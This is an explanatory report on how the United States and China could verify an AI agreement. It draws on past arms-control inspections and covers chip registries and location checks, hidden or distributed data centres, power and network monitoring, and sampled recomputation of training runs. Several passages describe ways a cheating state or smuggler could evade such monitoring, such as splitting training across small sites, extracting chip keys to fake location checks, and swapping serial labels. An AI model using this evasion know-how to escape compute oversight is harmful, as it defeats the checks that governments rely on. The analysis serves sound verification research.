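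The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed a disagreement about how to measure underground nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit these tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified the treaty, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. It preferred to bury a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens shows the size of the explosion. The Soviet Union preferred seismometers, which measure ground motion from far away.

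Scientists from both countries then jointly measured the force of one explosion in Nevada and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The design of the bombs remained secret. In 1990 the governments agreed on rules that used both methods, and the treaty took effect that December.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* names the experiment as a model for AI. Amodo has a commercial interest because it builds verification hardware, but the comparison is good. American and Chinese engineers could run computations in a test data centre, make false declarations about some of them and see which instruments detected the falsehoods. Neither country would have to reveal a real model or accept a limit first. Disputes like the one over CargoScan would also come up before a treaty depended on the instrument.

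### What remains between the United States and Russia

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, along with its ban on interfering with the satellites used to check compliance.

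Neither the United States nor Russia now has a treaty right to inspect the other's nuclear missiles and bombers. Each relies mainly on satellites and other intelligence, crisis hotlines, and a 1988 agreement to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles in advance. The 1974 test treaty still permits measurements of large nuclear explosions, but neither country has conducted a nuclear test for more than 30 years. OPCW inspections still cover both countries' chemical industries.

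After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, relations between the United States and Russia worsened and each had more reason to want information about the other's forces, but inspectors could not return. An AI agreement should therefore let each country learn something useful even if the other expels its inspectors.

### What past treaties have in common

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for patterns in data from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The data cover 99 compliance mechanisms, or ways of checking that parties keep their promises, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same data but counted 31 agreements. The percentages in the two analyses imply these numbers:

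| | States inspect each other | An institution inspects |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaties between two countries** | 58 mechanisms (95%) | 3 (5%) |
| **Treaties among more countries** | 20 (53%) | 18 (47%) |

Chennery and colleagues found that every clause protecting national technical means was in a treaty between two countries. Ten banned interfering with those means and seven banned hiding things from them. They also found that institutions used remote monitoring, such as permanently running cameras, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other, and that institutions were responsible for nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenging suspected violations.

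Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a treaty among many countries should have a dedicated inspectorate, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The historical support is weaker than they suggest, because states inspected each other in slightly more than half of the mechanisms in larger treaties. An agreement between only the United States and China would resemble the treaties in the first row. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate.

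The data don't show which mechanisms worked, and a right that nobody has used may count as much as daily checks at a factory gate. They also leave out failed negotiations, so they can't explain why governments refuse inspection. Many of the bilateral mechanisms probably come from a few treaties between Washington and Moscow, which makes 61 a misleadingly large sample. Institutions may use more remote monitoring because governments gave them jobs that require it, such as detecting nuclear tests, so adopting remote monitoring would not necessarily make an AI agreement more effective.

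### A three-layer inspectorate for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for an AI treaty with many members. It would deal with industry much as the OPCW does and borrow its technical design from the body that monitors the world for nuclear tests. Its work would have three layers:

- **Continuous monitoring:** A global network would collect data on power grids and chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud services, and information that companies volunteer.
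- **On-site inspection:** Inspectors would visit the most important data centres routinely, and others when the data looked unusual or a member asked.
- **Automatic challenges:** Certain anomalies in computing activity would trigger an inspection without any government having to make an accusation.

Automatic challenges address the main weakness of the chemical system, but they depend on a low rate of false alarms. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 data centres and wrongly flags 2 per cent of them each month. That would cause 240 unnecessary inspections a year, about as many industry inspections as the OPCW used to carry out each year. If members raised the threshold for an alarm, a cheater who knew the threshold could spread its work over time to avoid triggering one. A government could still refuse to admit the inspectors, although the refusal would be evidence that something was wrong.

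### How far the comparison with AI holds

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. But the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers many industrial chemicals, and its general purpose criterion shows that a treaty can ban a purpose while leaving the material legal. Checking the purpose is harder for AI, because an inspector can check declared chip-hours but has no equivalent of the chemical sample that an inspector can test, or of comparing the amount of a chemical with what a plant's products require.

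AI capabilities are expected to change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work. The INF Treaty offers a partial answer, because it set up a joint commission that could improve inspection procedures without amending the treaty. In December 1989, the two sides reduced the length that triggered a closer check at Magna from 3.68 to 3.25 metres. This was 18 months after the treaty took effect, by which time a frontier model would be out of date. A similar commission for AI would need technical staff who could settle most changes within weeks.

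Inspectors' pay is another problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. But not every inspector has to be a leading expert. At Votkinsk, a contractor supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans, according to FAS, including technicians, linguists and cooks. The team used instruments that specialists had designed. AI inspectors could work the same way when checking chips or running an agreed test. They would need scarcer expertise to judge whether an unfamiliar model was dangerous, and contractors with that expertise might have ties to the companies they inspect or to competitors.

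Private companies own most frontier AI, but governments have let foreign inspectors monitor private property before. The Magna plant belonged to the Hercules Corporation and kept operating while Soviet inspectors watched the 400 to 500 vehicles that came and went each week. The US government put up a two-mile fence and trained the employees in security. Hercules was a defence contractor, though, and the inspectors stayed outside. A cloud company would have to satisfy foreign customers whose data were on the inspected machines. Governments would also have to pass the necessary laws in time. Trapp notes that the United States was late in passing its law on chemical inspections and in declaring its chemical industry.

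The hardest difference between missiles and AI models to overcome is that models are easy to copy. Inspectors could watch a missile being cut up and know it was gone, but a developer can delete a model in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere. Training needs so many chips that the inspectors' best option is to monitor it, as they monitored missile production at Votkinsk. But they must detect a forbidden training run before it ends, because afterwards the developer can move the finished model to a data centre they do not know about.

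## Finding and counting chips and data centres

Inspectors can check a training run only if they know where the chips are. A country that wanted to train a forbidden model would therefore use chips its rivals had never counted.

The number it would need depends on the size of the run. At 40 per cent of its full speed of about 10^15 operations a second, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would complete:

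10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company now called SpaceXAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The hidden cluster would need four years to do that much computation. The table repeats the calculation for training runs of other sizes, assuming a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Share of world stock |
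|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.4 MW | 0.002% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 12 MW | 0.05% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 39 MW | 0.16% |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 161,000 | 193 MW | 0.8% |
| 6 × 10^26 | 200,000 | 240 MW | 1% |

By Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, 660,000 smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute, and China had a tenth of the world's, which implies a world total of about 20 million chips. If that stock has since doubled every nine months, as sales have, it is now nearly 50 million. One per cent of that could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, three times the compute used to train Grok 4.

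### What outsiders can see

A training run as large as Grok 4's would be hard to hide in one place. It would draw slightly more power than the computing equipment at Huawei's Horinger site, which Epoch AI measured from satellite images. Building such a site also takes many months, which gives observers time to notice it and ask who is buying the equipment. Intelligence services can also use intercepted messages and informers.

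Finished models can also contain clues about the chips used to train them. Researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that the developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States bars exports of those chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. This evidence is available only after training, and only if the developer publishes the weights.

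Small data centres are much easier to hide than large ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and AI used less than a fifth of the industry's power. Cooling would not reliably reveal a small site either, because some H100s can be air-cooled and a state could disguise the equipment.

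Developers can also combine small sites. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, and researchers have since found ways for distant sites to exchange data less often during training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. They think a state determined to cheat could easily afford this, even if splitting the run made it 30 per cent more expensive.

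With the same 30 per cent penalty, a training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 209,000 H100s, or 42 sites of 5,000. If observers had only an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each site, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^42), though they would then have to recognise that it was part of something larger. Satellites are therefore still useful against distributed training, because a cheater trying to hide from them has to build more sites and trust more people with the secret.

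### Why MIRI's researchers would track chips first

Scher and Thiergart wrote their study for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building very powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, partly because small sites are easy to hide.

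They also argue that data centres are too broad a target. Most of them contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks, so a state would be reluctant to let foreigners in. Inspectors who did get in would still have to look for AI chips.

The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants necessary for making them. Counting chips as they leave those plants would be easier for a government than searching every building in a rival's territory that has a few megawatts of power.

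This argument is strong for chips that TSMC makes, but much weaker for chips from Chinese factories, which foreign inspectors cannot enter. Scher and Thiergart also want governments to monitor the construction of data centres. Inspectors can use each method to check the other. For example, if satellite images show a new site with room for 50,000 chips and the registry lists none there, inspectors know to ask about that site.

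### From the factory to the rack

A full count needs the cooperation of manufacturers, owners and governments. It could work like this:

1. Factories report every advanced chip they make, and a registry gives each one a unique identity.
2. Each seller and buyer records the transfer, so that the chip has an unbroken chain of custody.
3. Owners declare which data centre houses the chip, and report resale, breakage and scrapping.
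4. Inspectors visit data centres to count chips. They can install cameras to detect any that leave.
5. Between visits, newer chips prove their approximate location remotely.

Belfield would introduce the registry first, then the chain of custody and random audits, and finally security features on the chips themselves.

Random audits can test a large registry by inspecting only a small share of the chips. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but has secretly sold 1,000 of them. Inspectors who pick 300 entries at random and ask to see those chips have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). However, these audits cannot find chips that nobody registered.

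Inspectors also need to confirm they have the right chip. *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, a dpa report published by wallstreet-online, cites a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, while the real servers went on to China. An inspector who only read the labels would have found nothing wrong. A better check requires the chip to generate a response using a secret key stored inside it.

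The same key makes remote location checks possible. A server at a known place sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, takes at least 38 milliseconds. If a reply arrives in two milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

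MIRI's *Summary* of the study warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a current chip. An ordinary computer in Singapore could then use the key to answer location checks meant for a chip in Shanghai. Secure location checks will therefore require better protection against tampering, whereas inspectors could start visiting data centres almost at once. But a remote check reveals less to a rival than a visit does, because it can show which region a chip is in without identifying the building.

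### How complete the count must be

If 1 per cent of chips are unaccounted for, a cheater could secretly use at most that share. The usable number would be lower, because some of the missing chips will be broken, wrongly recorded or scattered among small owners, and a cheater can use only those it can bring together. Plan A, the proposal for mutual checks between the United States and China, sets its own target for the share of chips to track.

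Hidden chips become more valuable the more an agreement restricts declared developers. If declared developers go on competing without limits, hiding 1 per cent of chips gives a cheater little advantage. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly nine times the 200,000 in the table. But if an agreement limited everyone to 10^26 FLOP, a cheater with 200,000 hidden chips could use six times that much compute in 90 days.

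A later MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and ban groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Enforcing the chip limit would mean finding clusters small enough for a university department to own. An arrangement that leaves competition in place can work with a much less exact count.

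### Chips that escape the count

Inspectors would have to find chips sold before tracking began through sales records, compulsory reports, visits and whistleblowers, as Scher and colleagues propose for their agreement. If the world's stock of chips keeps doubling every nine months, these chips will make up half of it nine months after tracking starts and a quarter after 18 months. But their number will not fall until they wear out, and each nine months of delay in starting doubles the number that inspectors must trace. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start tracking existing chips before any agreement exists.

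**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's low estimate of the chips smuggled into China is 290,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 200,000 in the example. The smuggled chips probably belong to many buyers, though a government could order some buyers to pool theirs. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At 2025 prices, each billion dollars would buy about 32,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

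Manufacturers may not know where their chips end up, and their own counts are weak evidence when they profit from further sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling had occurred "somewhere down the road", among the customers of his customers' customers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, after some of its inspections of shipments were blocked. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted at the hearing that Huang had claimed to have counted every Megaspeed chip, and that some had reportedly turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The Justice Department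 is still investigating.

**Chips made in China.** Outsiders can estimate Chinese production from the factories' equipment, much of which comes from the Netherlands and Japan, but only China can provide an exact count. American export controls may make counting harder by encouraging Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips. In December 2025 the United States decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, partly to slow China's move towards its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Each H200 had to pass through the United States for inspection, where American officials could count it.

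That count is now ending, because Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October 2026, The Indian Express reported. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and press American allies to do the same within 150 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). If the bill worked, China would make fewer chips, but it would also have even less reason to let anyone count them.

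Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about two and a half years after Grok 4 appeared, the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in 90 days, if its owner had access to the improved methods. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. Together, these trends would cut the power needed to train a model like Grok 4 from 193 megawatts to about 8 in two years. Satellites would then be unlikely to distinguish the site from an ordinary data centre.

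Better algorithms also help declared developers, so the owner of the largest clusters can stay ahead. If an agreement covers only the most capable models, monitors could therefore keep watching the largest owners. If it instead lowers its compute limit as algorithms improve, they would have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips. That could happen faster than the past trend suggests if AI systems automate research on algorithms.

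### American rules in December 2026

The main American controls apply to sales and customers, not to where the chips are. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would deny applications to sell certain chips to China, and it now considers each application separately. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped for use in the United States. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

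A further rule, which took effect on 19 November, covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give such companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Data centres that share their work count together towards the limit, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the chips among several sites.

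Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that some recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but shipments to them require monthly reports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that chip factories now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the strictest controls.

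Congress has not yet required chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved in March 2026, would do so. The version introduced in 2025, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the government 180 days after enactment to require location checks on exported chips. In early December, several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Senate has passed another bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from smugglers, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House has yet to vote on it.

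Nvidia was the first to act, saying on 30 November that it would require foreign neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each chip counts as two H100-equivalents, 100,000 chips would be only 1 per cent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents.

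Fleet Intelligence is software that runs on the customer's own servers and has no built-in GPS or remote off switch, as the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal explained in *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. A dishonest customer would control the machines that produce the evidence, so Nvidia's physical inspections still matter. Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers who refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

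China has warned Nvidia against putting tracking features in its chips. Nvidia argued in 2025 that kill switches and secret backdoors would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A location check need not include either, but Chinese officials have little reason to trust a check that an American company operates for the American government. The current rules also give China no information about the chips in American data centres. A mutual arrangement would need a location check that engineers from both countries could examine, and each side would have to declare its chips.

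## Checking what a data centre computed without seeing its secrets

Inspectors can't tell from a count of chips whether the chips were serving customers or training a forbidden model. They could find out by reading the data centre's files, but that would also let them steal the model's weights, the developer's methods and customers' private data. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to confirm what a data centre computed without exposing its contents.

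An article in War on the Rocks, a security policy publication, gives an example of a rule that would need such checks. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute, and carry it out only under monitoring. The example assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises. That is plausible if they expect development to continue, if neither thinks a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and if the harm from an emergency response to a rival's secret run could outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

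Limiting compute is a rough way to limit dangerous AI. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries might ideally require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough. They use pre-training compute instead because AI safety is still too poorly understood. Amodo lists claims that are more directly about the model, such as that a data centre is running only a model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is using only agreed code and data. Some of Amodo's tools can check several such claims and others only one, so it wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most.

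*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by the Safe AI Forum, divides the ways of checking such claims into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The boundaries are loose, but broadly, oversight relies on people with permission to look, such as embedded evaluators. Proof relies on evidence that a verifier can test without trusting whoever produced it, and infrastructure relies on equipment in or around the data centre. Shih and colleagues regard the three as complementary, and most of the designs below combine at least two.

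### Watching the network and the power supply

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. When thousands of chips train a large model, they usually exchange results after every small step. Chips that serve customers can work in much smaller groups, with little traffic between groups. The amount and timing of the traffic can therefore suggest what kind of work the chips are doing, even if the verifier can't read the data.

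An agreement could also limit the links themselves, so that chips exchange data quickly within a group but each group has only a slow connection to the rest of the building. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and sending one copy over a link that carries one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours. A long written answer to a customer takes up a few kilobytes and would cross the same link in less than a millisecond. A developer could therefore serve customers over such a link but could not train across groups in the usual way, which requires exchanging data on the scale of the full weights every few seconds.

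Newer training methods weaken this check because they exchange data much less often. In some later stages of training, a model also spends most of its time generating answers that it then learns from, which can look like ordinary service to customers. Slow links also have a commercial cost, because a company that has divided its chips into small groups can't easily combine them for a permitted training run or for a model that needs more chips.

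Electricity provides a second signal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an outsider could recognise forbidden training from the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. Kimpson used a coil around the supply cable to record the current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model to answer questions). He then fitted a statistical model to only the permitted activities, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unlike them. The test included five ways of disguising training.

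The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including the disguised training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are good results, and a delay of three seconds is negligible when a forbidden run takes 90 days. The false alarms matter more in a large data centre. If 32,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 3,600 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms at once, as they probably would during a large training run. Nobody yet knows how well that would work, because the false alarm rate is based on a single alarm, which is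 too little data for a reliable estimate.

The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the idle time, so everyone would notice that mistake. But if the recording is not genuine, the monitor can miss forbidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording. The monitor also treats all training as forbidden, so it cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a banned one.

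### Checking a training record by sampling

A verifier can check a permitted run by repeating parts of it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes audit trails that are difficult to falsify among its routes to verification, and a training record of this kind would be one:

1. During the run, the developer regularly saves the state of the model. The work between one saved state and the next is a segment, and the developer also keeps the code and data for each segment.
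2. The developer calculates a hash of each saved state and gives the hashes to the verifier. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and the verifier can't reconstruct the model from it.
3. Once the verifier has the hashes, it chooses segments at random.
4. In a secure place, a computer starts from the saved state at the beginning of each chosen segment, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the next saved state.

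The developer has to commit to the whole record before it learns which parts the verifier will test. The electronic mailboxes at enrichment plants work on the same principle.

Suppose a 90-day run has 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes each, and the verifier recomputes 300 of them. As in the random audit of a chip registry, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing a record that is 1 per cent false. The chance falls quickly if fewer segments are false:

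| False segments | Share of the record | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% |

In the game described earlier, a 95 per cent chance of detection deters cheating even for a very large prize, but a 26 per cent chance is too low even for an ordinary prize. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten false segments, the verifier would have to recompute about 2,600 segments, more than a quarter of the run.

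Whether ten false segments matter depends on the rule. In a run the size of Grok 4's, 1 per cent of the work is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 5 per cent of a 10^26 limit but five times the 10^24 limit in MIRI's proposed agreement. Rules about content are harder to check by sampling than rules about quantity, because a small amount of forbidden data may be enough to teach a model something dangerous.

Recomputing 300 of 10,000 segments takes 3 per cent as much compute as the original run. For a run like Grok 4's, which would occupy 161,000 H100s for 90 days, the verifier would need about 4,800 H100s for the same period. At 2025 prices, these would cost about $150 million, compared with $5 billion for the developer's chips. The verifier could reuse its chips for later checks.

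Shorter segments would reduce the computation needed for checking. With 100,000 segments, 300 checks would still have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a record that was 1 per cent false, but they would repeat only 0.3 per cent of the work. But the developer would have to keep ten times as many saved states. If each took up 10 terabytes, the storage needed would rise from 100,000 terabytes to a million.

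An honest developer may also fail the test. Chips round numbers, and thousands of chips working together may add them in a different order each time, so a repeated segment can end in a slightly different state. The verifier must either tolerate small differences, which weakens the check, or require the developer to use software that always performs the steps in the same order, which can be slower.

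A genuine record also proves only that the declared run took place as described, not what the other chips in the building were doing. Inspectors would have to combine the record with an account of all the chip-hours. They could use network taps or current sensors to check the chips that the owner described as idle or serving customers.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was correct and reveals nothing else about it, so nobody would have to repeat the calculation to check it. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so the method is impractical for a frontier training run today. It may become useful sooner for checking a few answers from a finished model.

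### Signed reports from the chips

Confidential computing encrypts a program and its data while a chip is working on them, so that even the owner of the machine can't read them. It usually comes with attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report identifying its software. Two countries could use it as follows:

1. They agree on a program, such as one that trains a model up to a declared limit and then stops.
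2. The chip loads the program and calculates its hash.
3. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.

This could cover a whole run instead of a sample, with little extra computing, and the verifier would never handle the model. Nvidia's H100 and later chips already offer confidential computing, but it mainly protects customers from the cloud company that rents them the chips. An international agreement would need it to withstand a government that owns the chips and can spend years studying them. MIRI's warning that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a current chip applies here as much as to location checks.

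The manufacturer is another weak point. China would have to trust reports signed with keys that an American company installed, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Neither government is likely to do so without independent evidence.

Recent advances in cryptography may also weaken the signatures that attestation relies on. In early December 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that American security agencies had issued a joint statement on these advances. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist attacks by quantum computers. The details were still unclear. If the advances make common signatures easier to forge, attestation will need a new signature method, and replacing the one built into millions of existing chips could be slow or impossible.

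### A data centre that both sides have checked

Harack and colleagues propose a scheme that would not require either side to trust every chip in the other's territory. Data centres would contain simple devices built only for verification, and a separate data centre that both sides have verified would run computations that keep each side's data private. This centre could be on neutral ground.

The verifier could repeat the 300 segments in the example at the shared centre. Devices in the developer's data centre would record the hashes, and the developer would encrypt the chosen segments and send them to the shared centre. Machines there would repeat the work and release only the result of the comparison. The developer would then need proof that the machines had erased its data, and Amodo lists proof of secure erasure among the supporting tools that some schemes need.

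About 5,000 H100s, drawing 6 megawatts, would be enough for this work. Inspecting a site of that size is far easier than inspecting every data centre in a country. Each government could take chips at random from the shipment and examine them in its own laboratory before the rest went into service. Harack and colleagues recommend making the infrastructure transparent while keeping the content of any tests secret. Both sides could then study the machines and software, but a developer couldn't prepare its model for the test questions.

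The shared centre would still briefly hold some of the most valuable files in the world. A flaw that both sides missed could expose them, which would benefit the country with the better hackers. American developers are ahead, so they may have more to lose from the arrangement than their Chinese competitors.

### The Glass Perimeter

The Glass Perimeter avoids the problem of agreeing on chips by letting each side use its own. It builds on a draft by the researcher Naci Cankaya and takes its name from the optical fibre that would form the boundary between the two parties. All data entering or leaving the data centre would travel through this fibre as light. A splitter, which contains no electronics and cannot alter the signal, would give each party a copy. The checks would work like this:

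1. The verifier's computer, inside the data centre, receives a copy of everything that leaves and calculates hashes of it.
2. It may send out only the signed hashes. The owner of the data centre calculates the same hashes and blocks the message if they don't match, so the verifier can't smuggle out secrets.
3. The owner keeps the customers' questions for an agreed time, along with a list describing each one in general terms.
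4. Thousands of times a day, the verifier chooses an answer to audit. The owner sends the original question and the model's weights to a sealed room in the data centre, where each side has a computer.
5. The computers repeat the calculation and check that the answer matches the hash and that the agreement allowed the work. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

If the verifier's computer finds a problem, the agreement could send the case to a neutral party's computer in the same room or to human inspectors.

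The statistics are the same as for the training record. If n random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules. Three hundred clean checks a day put the limit at 1 per cent, and 10,000 put it at 0.03 per cent, however large the data centre is. If the forbidden work is rare and every instance matters, even a limit of 0.03 per cent may be too high.

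This design protects secrets better than a network tap whose owner can take away the data, because each side can inspect everything the other sends out. The sealed room poses the greatest risk to the developer, because the verifier's computer can read the developer's model weights there. Both sides would depend on cameras, seals and tamper-evident cases to prevent anything but the verdict from leaving the room.

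Cankaya designed the system mainly for inference, where a computer can repeat each question and answer separately. Training involves long stretches of work between saved states, and repeating one stretch could occupy the whole data centre. Newer methods divide training among groups of chips that exchange data only occasionally. These methods make slow links a weaker safeguard, but they could make recomputation easier because an auditor might be able to repeat the work of just one group. Nobody has yet shown that this works for training at frontier scale.

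### Verifying a pause or verifying a race

An agreement could ban frontier training but let data centres keep running approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls checking compliance with such an agreement "inference-only verification". Training verification instead confirms that a training run stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. This is technically harder but allows some training to continue.

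Lui sees growing interest in putting inference first. *AI 2040*, a set of policy proposals, recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later. Lui warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to inference, though she does not think the work is useless.

Her warning is especially relevant if the companies being monitored go on competing. Under a ban on frontier training, companies could still compete using their existing models, but not by developing new frontier ones. The tools with the clearest designs and results are best suited to such a ban. Kimpson's monitor treats training as a violation, and the Glass Perimeter was built around questions and answers. Monitoring developers who keep training requires methods such as the sampled training record, which are harder to use at full scale.

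The order of development may still make sense for emergencies. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. With working verification tools, the data centres could resume serving customers. He describes himself as a non-expert, but the reasoning is sound, because a pause that also stopped every AI service would be very expensive and governments would be less likely to agree to it.

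### What states can verify now and in five years

None of these methods is ready to support an agreement between rivals. Some use equipment that anyone can buy, while others have been proposed but not built.

| Method | What exists in December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Network taps and slow links** | Ordinary network equipment | Devices that both sides trust, tested in a working AI data centre |
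| **Current sensors** | A prototype, tested by Kimpson | Tests on large numbers of chips |
| **Sampled recomputation** | Hashes, which are in everyday use, and early tools for inference | Reliable repetition of very large training runs |
| **Confidential computing** | A feature of current AI chips | Protection against a state that owns the chips |
| **Zero-knowledge proofs** | Proofs for small calculations | A much lower computing cost |
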